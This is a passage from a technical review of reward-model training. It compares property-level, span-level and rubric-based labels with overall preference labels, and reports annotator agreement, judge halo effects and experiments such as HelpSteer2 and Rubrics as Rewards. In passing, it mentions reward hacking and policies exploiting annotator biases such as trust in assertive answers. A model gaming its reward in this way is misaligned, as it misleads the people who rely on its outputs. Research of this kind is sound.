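Telling the judges to ignore other properties didn't reliably help. Deleting irrelevant remarks from their written reasoning before they chose a score reduced the average gap by about 0.02 for each of three models. Sunkavalli asked six cheaper judges for each essay mark in a separate call, which cut the median residual correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. However, in Li and Chaturvedi's experiments, separate scoring clearly reduced the gap for only one of three models.

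A low correlation between property ratings isn't always a good sign either, because random errors also weaken correlations. Parthasarathy and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ratings of different image properties were much less correlated with each other than people's were, but its ratings had correlations of only 0.34 to 0.50 with human ratings of the same properties. If half of the variance in each set of ratings is noise, two properties with a true correlation of 0.8 will have a measured correlation of only 0.4.

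### Reliability in essay marking and translation

Examiners distinguish *holistic* scoring, which gives an essay one mark, from *analytic* scoring, which gives separate marks for parts such as organisation and grammar. Adding up analytic marks can make the total more reliable because some errors cancel out, but a halo limits this gain. If k marks have equally large errors with a correlation of h, the error variance of their average, relative to that of a single mark, is

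(1 + (k − 1)h) / k

For five marks with unrelated errors, this is 0.20. If Sunkavalli's residual correlations of 0.31 and 0.16 are correlations between errors, it is 0.45 for marks given together and 0.33 for marks given in separate calls. Five marks given together are then worth about two independent marks, and five given in separate calls are worth about three.

Research on machine translation compares the formats more directly. In *multidimensional quality metrics* (MQM), annotators mark each error in a translation and classify its type and severity. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) reports that crowdworkers' evaluations correlated poorly with MQM labels from professional translators, but the difference could be due to expertise as well as format. According to *MQM-APE* (2024), agreement between MQM annotators was 0.584 for English–German and 0.412 for Chinese–English, significantly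 better than for methods that use an overall score.

In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), annotators who only chose the better of two translations agreed with each other more than annotators who marked errors in one translation at a time. The second group also marked errors less consistently across translations of the same text, because they weren't comparing the translations directly.

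Some of the reliability of overall preference labels may come from annotators seeing two responses together, which they can also do when giving property labels. Wang and colleagues had annotators rate both responses to a prompt in sequence for this reason.

### Why annotators disagree

*Hidden Consensus* (2026) notes that annotators can prefer different responses because of ambiguous language, subjective interpretation or different values, as well as error. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined response pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 on which annotators made opposite choices, excluding pairs where no annotator had more than a slight preference.

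Groups of annotators can also apply different standards consistently. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used two sets of human ratings for the same 1,600 summaries, one from three experts and one from five crowdworkers. One language-model judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. Each panel's combined ratings were reliable, and the experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the judge's scores did. Reliable ratings show that a panel is measuring something consistently, but it may not be what the developer intended to measure.

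*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that typical annotators were also routinely inconsistent with themselves when scoring similar prompts, so removing a few careless people wouldn't solve the problem.

People's stated values explain only some of these differences. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 participants said how much seven properties mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses. Ratings tracked features that the survey hadn't mentioned, such as length, layout and wording typical of refusals, at least as closely as they tracked text measures of the seven properties. Participants who prioritised a property favoured models that other people considered strong on it, but they did not favour responses that scored higher on the text measure of that property.

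Concrete requests were more informative. Participants who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation. A developer setting the weight on length may learn more from such requests than from asking people how important conciseness is.

The same distinction affects the reasons annotators write down. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, 49% of justifications mentioned correctness and 31% mentioned verbosity. Wang and colleagues found that only 5.9% of their annotators' justifications mentioned stylistic factors, which they attribute to their instructions to focus on substance. Annotators may also be unaware of how style affects them. In PRISM, people's stated reasons for a choice reflected how they perceived the response more than its measurable features.

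Written feedback can make annotators agree more often. In *Align Anything* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), ten annotators compared 100 pairs of responses for each of eight tasks. Adding written feedback on the responses' strengths, weaknesses and possible improvements raised agreement from 73.2% to 74.1% for text, and by five to eight percentage points for tasks involving images, audio or video.

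### Scale steps and combined ratings

A longer scale can separate responses that would tie on a shorter one, if raters use the extra steps. Stureborg and colleagues found that GPT-4's average correlation with experts was 0.339 on a 1–5 scale, 0.428 on a 1–10 scale, and 0.383 on a 1–100 scale. On the longest scale, the models they tested often gave round numbers such as 90 and rarely went below 60. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found similar bunching in later judges' overall ratings. Some judges gave even rejected responses an average rating between 7 and 8, and at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent score for the same response.

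Raters may also differ in strictness. Sunkavalli's judges gave the same Brazilian essays average scores up to 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale, even though all the judges' scores had similar correlations with human scores. Trained human raters of the English essays differed by only about 1% of the scale. A fixed difference in strictness cancels out when one rater compares two responses, but not when a dataset combines ratings of different responses from different raters.

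Averaging graded ratings may waste information. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, asked 39 people in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, with answers on an 11-point scale. They used some people's answers to predict the distribution of the others' answers, either by averaging (with an adjustment for small samples) or with a trained model. The trained model needed about 54% fewer people to match averaging on the 11-point scale, and 44% fewer after the researchers reduced the answers to five points. With yes-or-no answers, it had almost no advantage.

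To see why, suppose the aim is to predict how many people would give a rating of 2 or lower. Averaging only counts the people in the sample who did, so it treats a 3 and a 5 alike. A trained model can learn that others are less likely to give low ratings when one person gives a 5. The study didn't involve AI responses, so the savings might differ for ratings of accuracy or tone.

For yes-or-no labels, the rule for combining answers can matter more. Hosking and colleagues took the most common answer among the annotators. Suppose each of four annotators has a 40% chance of noticing a subtle factual error. At least one will mark it 87% of the time, but three or more will mark it only 18% of the time. A majority rule removes many correct reports of such errors, which may account for some of the difference between the crowdworkers and the researchers. Accepting any single report would catch more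 errors but would also produce more false alarms.

### From labels to trained models

None of these studies shows how a trained model would behave. A reward model can average out random mistakes across thousands of labels, but it can also learn a bias that annotators share, such as trusting assertive responses. How much the policy then exploits that bias depends on the rest of the training.

Hosking and colleagues offer only preliminary evidence on this point. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. But the two models also differed in size, training data and how their developers used preference labels. To isolate the effect of the labels, researchers would need to train one copy of a model on overall labels and another on property labels for the same responses.

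## Training experiments with human property labels

Wu and colleagues ran a comparison close to this one in 2023. They first trained T5-large, a small language model, on 1,000 examples of answering ambiguous factual questions from Wikipedia passages. They then trained one version further with rewards based on marked errors and another with a reward based on overall preferences. The same group of crowdworkers supplied both kinds of label for about 2,800 questions. For the property labels, a worker marked and corrected the errors in one answer per question. For the overall labels, a worker compared four answers in pairs, so the two versions of the model didn't learn from identical responses.

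Workers sorted errors into three categories, each with its own unit of text:

| Error category | Unit of text | Weight | Agreement between two workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | 0.3 | 83% |
| Incorrect or unverifiable facts | Sentence | 0.5 | 92% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 0.3 | 85% |

These are raw agreement percentages, which can be high by chance. Workers called 75% of answers incomplete, so two people labelling at random at that rate would agree 62.5% of the time. The 85% raw agreement corresponds to a chance-corrected agreement of 0.60.

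The reward models for relevance and facts gave +1 to a segment without an error and −1 to a segment with one, while the model for completeness scored the whole answer. The policy's reward was the weighted sum described earlier, with the weights in the table. Leaving aside completeness and the drift penalty, a true but irrelevant sentence earns 0.5 for its facts and loses 0.3 for its irrelevance, a net gain of 0.2. If a comma splits the sentence into two irrelevant parts, it loses 0.6 for irrelevance, a net loss of 0.1.

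### What training on marked errors changed

Both kinds of labelling took about six minutes per question, since comparing several long answers is also slow. The workers then judged the trained models' answers to 200 new questions. Training on marked errors led to fewer factual errors, less irrelevance and less repetition than training on preferences. Compared with the starting model, preference training reduced factual errors but increased irrelevance and repetition.

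On completeness, workers preferred the property-trained model's answer for 19.5% of questions and the other model's answer for 9.5%, with ties on the rest. If the two models were equally good, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. Workers were much more evenly divided on which answer was better overall. They chose the property-trained model's answer for 30.5% of questions (61 wins) and the other model's for 24.5% (49 wins), with 45% tied. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly 30% of the time. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that property labels reduced particular errors, but only weak evidence that people liked the answers more.

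Wu and colleagues also compared the reward models. The completeness model picked the better answer in 70.9% of pairs and the overall preference model in 57.2%, where guessing would get 50%. They take this as a sign that overall quality is more ambiguous to judge. But they used a rule to create the completeness pairs, rather than taking them directly from human comparisons. For each corrected answer, they found the passage sentences it drew on and ranked other answers by how well they covered the same sentences. A rule like this produces more consistent labels than people do, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

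The separate rewards also let Wu and colleagues change one part of the training at a time. They varied the weight on relevance in some runs and removed one reward model in others. In the table, the relevance and facts columns give the share of segments that the reward models scored as error-free, and completeness is an average score. Results for the runs with different weights are from the test questions, and results for the other four runs are from the development questions.

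| Training setting | Average length | Relevance | Facts | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance weight 0.4 ("short") | 74.9 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 |
| Relevance weight 0.3 ("medium") | 98.7 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 |
| Relevance weight 0.2 ("long") | 109.6 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 |
| All three reward models | 101.8 | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 |
| No relevance reward | 179.3 | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 |
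| No facts reward | 78.1 | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 |
| No completeness reward | 93.9 | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 |

Without the relevance reward, the policy copied long stretches of the passages. Without the facts reward, its answers were brief, didn't use the passages and contained made-up claims. A developer can trace a behaviour to a named part of the reward by removing that part and retraining, which isn't possible with a single overall score.

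Changing one weight also affects other properties, though. Raising the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 made answers more relevant, but also shorter, less complete and less often factual. The invented sentence with a comma is true but irrelevant, so its reward is 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.1 at the lowest weight and −0.3 at the highest. Background sentences are the ones the policy can most safely copy from its sources, so discouraging them removes some of its most accurate text. The scores in the table should be read with caution because they come from the same reward models that trained the policy, but Wu and colleagues also read 30 examples and found the expected pattern in 24.

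### How much of the gain comes from location

Because the marked errors supplied both a property and a location, the question-answering results can't show which of the two helped. In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues changed location alone. They trained GPT-2 to continue web text without becoming toxic, and the only property was toxicity, as scored from 0 to 1 by an existing classifier called Perspective. One version of the model received the reward 1 − toxicity at the end of the text. The other received a reward after each sentence:

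reward for sentence j = toxicity(sentences 1 to j − 1) − toxicity(sentences 1 to j)

If toxicity is 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5 after the first, second and third sentences, the rewards are −0.1, −0.5 and +0.1. They add up to −0.5, the negative of the final toxicity, because the intermediate values cancel. The total therefore differs from the whole-text reward only by a constant, but the model receives part of it after each sentence.

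Toxicity, measured as the worst of four samples per prompt, fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the whole-text reward and to 0.081 with sentence rewards. Locating the reward more precisely was enough to make the reduction almost 1.8 times as large, and the text also stayed more fluent. The result doesn't show how much location contributed to the gains in question answering, but it means those gains can't be credited to named properties without further evidence.

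Developers can get rewards for parts of a text without property labels. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) presents a way to learn sentence scores from preferences between whole responses. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes several related methods that use the structure of the reward model or its loss to derive a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) from overall labels.

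Location doesn't always help this much. In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) had the language model Claude 2 make small improvements to rejected responses, then trained a reward model to score the edited version above the original. With one reward at the end of each response, the resulting policy beat a reference model 51.2% of the time, compared with 46.5% for ordinary preference training. Giving every token its own reward halved the training time but raised the win rate only to 51.6%, well within the margin of error of 1.8 points. Most of the improvement came from using pairs that differed in a few words, and no label named a property. Claude also judged the results, so some of the improvement may reflect a bias shared by the editing and judging models.

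### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets allow a comparison of property labels and overall labels without marked spans, because annotators rated whole responses. *HelpSteer* defines correctness as including all the relevant facts without errors, coherence as consistent and clear expression, complexity as the intellectual depth of the response, and verbosity as its amount of detail. In that dataset, these four ratings together account for 73% of the variance in the fifth, helpfulness, which is an overall rating.

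Wang and colleagues released HelpSteer2 in June 2024 and suggested that property ratings give a reward model more information than binary preferences do. A reward model built on Llama 3 70B scored 88.8 on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2, but 73.9 after training on the much larger HH-RLHF, which has overall labels. However, the same base model scored 66.1 after training on the original HelpSteer, which has the same five properties as HelpSteer2. HelpSteer had one annotator per response, while HelpSteer2 had at least three, and its prompts were different and its responses weaker. Since models trained on two datasets with the same properties differed by almost 23 points, comparing datasets in this way can't show which kind of label is better.

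A few months later, the overall preferences in HelpSteer2-Preference made a fairer test possible. Wang and colleagues trained reward models from the same base, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, on different labels for the same responses. The models' RewardBench scores are percentages of correct choices, averaged over four kinds of task.

| Labels used in training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five properties | 92.4 |
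| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, with strength as a margin | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, with strength as a multiplier | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons with a multiplier | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1 |

The multiplier is a simple change to the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −m × log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". In the pasta example, where the scores differ by 0.8 in the right direction, a "much better" label gives a loss of 1.11 when m is a multiplier, compared with 2.31 when m is a margin. The multiplier gives strong preferences more weight without requiring a three-point gap between scores. The extrapolation in the last row moves the network's parameters further in the direction that training on comparisons had already moved them.

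Adding four properties to helpfulness lowered the score by 0.6 points. That is about the size of the sampling error for a test with 2,985 items, so it is weak evidence that the extra ratings did harm. It is better evidence that they didn't help, because the five-property model had the advantage of weights chosen on the test itself. Wang and colleagues tried weights from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 for every property and kept the combination that scored highest on RewardBench, at 92.4. One of the roughly four million combinations puts all the weight on helpfulness, so the model's helpfulness output can't have scored higher than that on its own. Learning the other properties therefore didn't make the model better at judging helpfulness.

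The correlations between the ratings help explain this. The correctness ratings repeat most of the information in the helpfulness ratings, and measuring verbosity well does not raise the benchmark score.

Cleaning the labels mattered more than choosing their format. Agreement between annotators on the raw comparisons was 0.489, close to the 0.465 for the first helpfulness ratings. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements of each pair, then dropped near-ties and pairs on which even those three differed widely. Agreement rose to 0.878, above the 0.791 for the final helpfulness ratings, but mostly because the hard cases had been removed. When they put back the pairs with wide disagreement, the score of the best model without extrapolation fell from 93.7 to 92.7, and to 92.3 when they also used every annotator's judgement.

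The comparisons contained information that the ratings lacked. In 45.5% of pairs where both responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them. Wang and colleagues also converted the helpfulness ratings into comparisons and used those for the second stage of training. The model scored 92.9, no better than with ratings alone, but it scored 93.7 with real comparisons.

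Written reasons were less useful. Wang and colleagues trained a model to write out an annotator's explanation and then name the better response. It scored 88.1, while a version trained only to name the better response scored 90.0. The explanations were free text, and there were only about 6,600 pairs, so more structured reasons might have done better.

RewardBench measures only how often a model reproduces an overall choice. Separate ratings for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity do not improve accuracy on it, and reduce it only slightly. They may still be worth having for explainability. The five-property model's outputs usually stay between 0 and 4, and the guidelines define each number. The best comparison-trained model gave RewardBench responses scores from −33.5 to 2.65, and a response scored −15 was as likely to be good as bad.

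Wang and colleagues trained policies using both kinds of reward model. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests with responses judged by a language model, policies trained with PPO scored 58.6 with their best comparison-trained reward model and 49.3 with the five-property model from HelpSteer2. The difference can't be attributed to the labels alone, because the property model was built on an older version of Llama and was already less accurate at judging responses.

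### Reward models that predict properties first

A reward model can produce property scores alongside an overall score, or it can compute the overall score from the properties. Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, tested the second design on image generation. Their model has two stages:

image and prompt → property scores s₁, …, s₁₂ → overall score = Σ w(k) × s(k)

The first stage was trained to predict the properties, and the second was then trained to find the weights that best predict people's overall ratings. This is a *concept bottleneck model*, so called because everything that affects the final score has to pass through the named properties. If the model gives an image a low score, a developer can look at the twelve predicted property values and see, for instance, that the predicted distortion was high. If the image isn't distorted, the developer can correct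 that value and recompute the score.

The bottleneck also prevents the model from learning to reward anything outside the list, such as an image's colours, unless its property scores carry information not covered by their names, a fault called concept leakage.

Collins and colleagues used about 5,000 images, each with overall ratings from nine people. The twelve properties covered image quality, such as whether the image was photorealistic or chaotic, and whether its objects, actions, attributes and relations matched the prompt. The property labels came from automated systems rather than people. A model called PaLI rated the eight quality properties, and a question-answering system checked the match with the prompt.

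The model trained directly on overall ratings predicted new ratings better than any of the two-stage models. Its advantage was even larger for a fixed labeling budget, assuming each property costs as much to label as an overall rating. Two-stage models predicted better when they used properties about matching the prompt as well as image quality, but still not as well as the direct model.

The difference almost disappeared when Collins and colleagues used the reward models to choose images. They generated new images, selected those that each model scored highly, and asked people to compare the selections. People preferred the overall model's selections 25.6% of the time and the two-stage model's 24.9% of the time, and were unsure the remaining 49.5% of the time. When asked about single properties, they were unsure in 31.3% of cases for distortion and up to 98.6% for humour. A reward model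 that is noticeably worse at predicting ratings can therefore still select images that people like about as much, at least when the available images are this similar.

The human test also recorded how long each judgement took. An overall judgement took 52.7 seconds on average and a judgement of distortion 56.1, while the other seven quality properties took between 12.8 and 24.1 seconds each. Judging all eight properties took about 186 seconds, three and a half times as long as one overall judgement. Wu and colleagues found that property labels took no extra time, but their workers had to read long answers and check them against passages before giving any kind of label. People can take in an image at a glance, so each extra question adds proportionally more time.

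To find out why the properties hadn't helped, Collins and colleagues replaced people's ratings with artificial ones. A decision tree labeled each image good or bad based on whether PaLI judged it photorealistic, then visually compelling, then chaotic. A two-stage model trained on these three properties predicted the tree's labels better than a model trained on those labels alone. Adding the other five properties made little difference, and a model trained on only those five did far worse than the one trained without property labels.

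This supports the explanation that the twelve properties in the first test were not the ones people cared about, but the artificial test also removed another problem. PaLI supplied both the property labels and the answers to the decision tree's checks, so the labels were correct by construction. In the first test, PaLI may have disagreed with people about what counts as captivating or chaotic. Collins and colleagues list this mismatch as one possible cause of their result, along with the simplicity of the two-stage model and their averaging of ratings for different uses, such as T-shirts and presentation slides. The experiment is good evidence that a bottleneck with the wrong properties does harm, but it provides little evidence about property labels from people because it didn't use any.

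### Newer comparisons

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) is the closest recent match to the experiment by Wu and colleagues. Four annotators read pairs of long responses from Llama 3.1 8B, marked passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and chose the better response overall. This took 455 seconds per pair, compared with 419 for the overall choice alone.

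The researchers gave the reasons to the same language model instead of turning them into scores, and the model rewrote the disliked passages one at a time. Each rewrite produced a training pair, with the new version as the better response and the previous version as the worse one. The researchers trained the policy directly on such pairs, without a separate reward model. People compared the results on 40 new prompts, and the table shows their choices converted into Elo points.

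| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1383 |
| Two responses with an overall preference | 277 | 1465 |
| Original and first rewrite | 277 | 1525 |
| Original and final version | 277 | 1612 |
| Successive rewrites, random subset | 277 | 1620 |
| Successive rewrites, all | 1,303 | 1634 |

With equal numbers of pairs, successive rewrites beat overall preferences by 155 points, which means winning about 71% of comparisons. The human evidence is weaker than this suggests, because the whole table is based on 263 comparisons. The gap between overall preferences and the full set of rewrites is 169 points, with a 95% interval of 4 to 247. Far more comparisons by a language-model judge also showed a large gap.

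This is a real advantage on an overall human verdict, which Wu and colleagues didn't clearly find. But rewriting also gave the policy new and usually better text, which overall labels couldn't provide. It also produced pairs that differ mainly in one passage, whereas two independent responses differ in many ways. Xu and colleagues got an improvement from edited pairs without any reasons, so the reasons may have contributed little here. CH-Wang and colleagues raise this possibility when they ask what would happen if annotators marked passages without giving reasons and the model had to guess what was wrong.

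The annotators agreed moderately on overall preferences (0.47) but hardly at all on which passages to mark and why. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that annotators didn't have to list every fault, so two people could mark different passages and still accept each other's complaints. This is a fair defence of using the labels as material for rewriting. It would be a weaker defence of publishing them as a record of what the model was supposed to learn, because a different annotator would have produced a very different record.

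Other researchers have used property ratings alongside overall labels. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained a reward model with two outputs, an overall score learned from 80,000 preference pairs and a set of property scores learned from HelpSteer2. They used only HelpSteer2 responses that were also in the preference pairs, so the property ratings added no new text to the training data. They used the reward model on prompts from a different source, where reward hacking is more likely, and measured the true quality of the responses with a larger reward model.

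Averaging the scores of separately trained property and overall preference models helped during PPO, but the average did worse than the overall model alone at picking the best of many responses, because the property model was too weak. Training one network to produce both kinds of score worked better in both settings. That network's overall score did about as well alone as when averaged with its property scores.

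The property ratings therefore seem to have improved the network's internal representation of responses, which the network also uses to compute the overall score. This is useful for a developer who wants a more robust reward model, but it doesn't make the overall score explainable. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a high overall score guarantees a minimum average across the properties. A response can still reach that average with a low score for correctness if its scores for coherence and verbosity are high. The study also measured true quality with a model trained on overall preferences, so it can't show whether any particular property improved.

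For image generators, *Beyond Binary Preference* (2026) reports slightly better results from training on separate properties than from training on binary preferences. One automated quality score rose from 0.2921 to 0.3039, but three others changed by less than 0.2%. The average number of faults per image fell from 5.27 to 5.18. With half of the property data, the method no longer had a consistent advantage over binary preferences.

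### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments measured different things. Wu and colleagues counted specific errors, and rewards for avoiding those errors reduced them. RewardBench and the first test by Collins and colleagues measured how well a model reproduces overall judgements, and models trained on overall judgements did as well or better. When people compared whole outputs, two experiments found no clear difference, and the one that found a clear difference had also used rewriting.

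A reward model can compute its final score only from property scores, which makes them a bottleneck, or it can produce them as an extra output, as the network of Zhang and colleagues does. A missing or badly measured property directly damages the final score in a bottleneck, whereas a model with the extra output can still use everything else in the response. The two designs suit different purposes because only the bottleneck forces the final score to depend on property scores that a person can inspect.

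None of these experiments changes only whether human annotators name a property. One that did would need four sets of labels for the same responses:

| | Whole response | Each sentence |
|---|---|---|
| No property named | Is it good overall? | Is this sentence good? |
| Property named | Is it accurate? Relevant? Complete? | Is this sentence accurate? Relevant? |

The difference between the columns would show the effect of location, and the difference between the rows would show the effect of naming properties. Every group of annotators should get the same total time, even if some groups label fewer responses, so that the comparison accounts for how long each kind of label takes. The researchers would train the same base model on each set of labels and use separate data to choose any weights. For a method that uses rewriting, they could keep the marked passages and hide the reasons from the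 rewriting model.

New annotators should then judge the finished models both overall and on each property, including properties that nobody labelled in training. If the true overall split were 30.5% better, 24.5% worse and 45% tied, the researchers would need about 1,200 overall comparisons, six times as many as Wu and colleagues collected, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

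## Training experiments with written criteria scored by language models

In the experiments with human labels, annotators judged the same few properties for every prompt. Once language models could do the labelling, it became practical for developers to use a separate list of requirements for each prompt and to check every response the policy generated during training. For the pasta question, a rubric can include a check for whether the response says that pasta takes longer to cook, instead of a rating of its accuracy from 0 to 4.

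Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe a version of this method that many later experiments use as a baseline. A language model reads the prompt and a reference answer, then writes 7 to 20 criteria, each with a level of importance. Another language model, the judge, marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0). The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

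reward = Σ w(k) × c(k) / Σ w(k)

Here c(k) is the verdict on criterion k and w(k) is its weight. Gunjal and colleagues used weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which they worded so that avoiding the fault earns the credit. An invented rubric for the pasta question might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
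|---|---|---|---|
| Says that pasta takes longer to cook (essential) | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains that air pressure is lower (important) | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Adds a practical cooking tip (optional) | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Avoids false statements about cooking (pitfall) | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

Response A gets 2.6 / 2.9 = 0.90 and response B gets 1.0 / 2.9 = 0.34. B's compliment to the user does not affect its score, because no criterion mentions flattery.

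This reward trains the policy directly, without a reward model trained on preferences. Most of the experiments below use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), in which the policy generates several responses to the same prompt. Training makes a response more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below.

### Criteria compared with overall judgements

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested the trained models on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of health questions with rubrics written by physicians.

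| What the judge used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating, prompt only | 23.9 |
| Overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8 |

Rubrics did better than overall ratings both without a reference answer (by 8.1 points) and with one (by 4.2). Models stronger than the judge usually wrote the rubrics, so the gain might have come from their knowledge. But rubrics that GPT-4o-mini itself wrote without reference answers led to a score of 32.7, and rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model led to 31.9. Writing down the requirements before judging therefore seems to help even without a stronger model's knowledge.

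In every rubric row, though, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10. This version did best overall. Gunjal and colleagues describe the weighted sum as easier to interpret but brittle, because its weights are difficult to tune. The table is therefore good evidence that telling a judge what to look for helps, but much weaker evidence that adding up separate verdicts does. HealthBench also awards points for meeting criteria, which favours policies trained on criteria. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the relative gain over overall ratings was at most 7%, compared with 31% on HealthBench.

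*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) started from human judgements instead. Up to three annotators had written a paragraph of feedback on each response in an Nvidia dataset. A language model turned the feedback into yes-or-no principles, such as "includes inline comments: no", and quoted the words that supported each one. The researchers kept a principle only if every other annotator of that response had made a similar point, which reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. In a small check, the majority of three volunteers agreed with 88.9% of the extracted principles.

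Their reward model receives a prompt, a response and a principle, and its score is log P(yes) − log P(no). A 0.8 probability of "yes" gives a score of 1.39. The table compares this model with a Bradley–Terry model trained on overall preferences between the same responses. Both benchmarks measure how often a model picks the better of two responses.

| Training labels | Principle used in the test | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
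|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preferences | None | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Yes or no for helpfulness | Helpfulness | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Yes or no for many principles | Accuracy for every item | 81.9 | 70.9 |
| Yes or no for many principles | Chosen for each type of item | 83.6 | 76.3 |

On JudgeBench, 5.4 of the 7.4 points gained over training on overall preferences appear only when the researchers choose a principle to suit each type of item. A Bradley–Terry model can't use the chosen principle. Being able to use it is an advantage for someone who knows which property matters, but the 5.4 points aren't evidence that the labels taught the model more about quality in general.

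RM-Bench gives better evidence of that. On its hard pairs, where the worse response has the more elaborate style, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 80.5%. On its easy pairs, where style favours the better response, the preference-trained model was more accurate, at 89.2% to 85.5%. One would expect this pattern if overall preferences had taught that model to rely partly on style.

Wang and colleagues also trained policies from Qwen3-32B. The score on Arena Hard v2 rose from 44.0 to 47.5 with the preference-trained reward model and to 55.6 with one based on principles. However, the principle-based model generated reasoning before each verdict, using roughly a hundred times as much computation, so the labels may account for only part of the difference.

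### Comparing drafts on one criterion at a time

Motwani and colleagues had the judge choose between drafts instead of giving each one an absolute score, which they argue is easier. In their experiments, Qwen3-4B wrote eight drafts per prompt, and a frozen copy of the same model compared them in pairs. A draft's reward on a criterion was the share of other drafts it beat. Training began with one criterion and added another every 100 steps. The newest criterion got half the total weight and the older ones shared the rest equally, so with four criteria the weights were 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6.

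Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time. For comparisons with other training methods, GPT-5.2 judged the stories:

| Training method | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|
| One absolute score from the whole rubric | 57.5% |
| Absolute scores, criteria added gradually | 55.7% |
| Comparisons, all criteria from the start | 69.6% |
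| Comparisons, criteria added gradually | 73.9% |

Comparing drafts produced most of the improvement on stories, while adding criteria gradually produced most of it on HealthBench. On HealthBench, the full method gained 14.6 points over the original model, the version with absolute scores gained 13.4, and a standard rubric reward gained 8.3. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can check health criteria, such as whether a response lists all the side effects of a treatment, without a second response for comparison.

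Their 13 general criteria also did about as well on HealthBench as rubrics written for each prompt, which gained 13.5 points. Gunjal and colleagues had found generic criteria clearly worse, so how training uses criteria may matter as much as how specific they are.

In another test, Motwani and colleagues trained models on one criterion alone, such as plot coherence. Performance on that criterion kept improving for 200 steps, but overall story quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined.

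### Writing rubrics from preference pairs

A developer who already has overall preference labels can ask a language model to explain them. In *CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a large model describes the strengths and faults of both responses in a pair, quotes evidence for each point, and writes a short rubric that explains the difference. *CDRRM* keeps a rubric only if a judge that follows it chooses the response originally labeled as better.

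They trained a smaller model to write such rubrics from 3,000 examples. With these rubrics, an 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 85.8% on three benchmarks without further training. The best conventional reward model they tested, which had 70 billion parameters, averaged 81.4%. The conventional model did better on RewardBench, scoring 95.1% to the judge's 90.4%. Most of the judge's advantage came from RM-Bench, where it scored 86.1% to the conventional model's 70.9%.

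Since many explanations can fit the same preference, a rubric that reproduces a choice may not contain the annotator's reason for it. Liu and colleagues deleted some of the criteria from rubrics made with an earlier method and retrained a reward model on what was left. Accuracy changed by at most 0.42 points from 95.65. They conclude that many criteria were redundant. The result also means that a reader can't tell from high accuracy which listed criteria mattered.

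*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies a similar method to images and merges the rubrics from many pairs into a single rubric. With that rubric, language models that can read images agreed with people's preferences 1.7 to 6.3 percentage points more often. Training an image generator with the rubric raised its score on GenEval, a test of whether images match their prompts, from 0.66 to 0.80. The reward was still a single choice between two images, so people can read the criteria but can't see how much each one affected the choice.

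### Treating verdicts as evidence of quality

Suppose three criteria have equal weights, and two responses each meet two of them. One response fails the hardest criterion and the other fails the easiest. A weighted sum gives both responses a score of 0.67, so training treats them alike.

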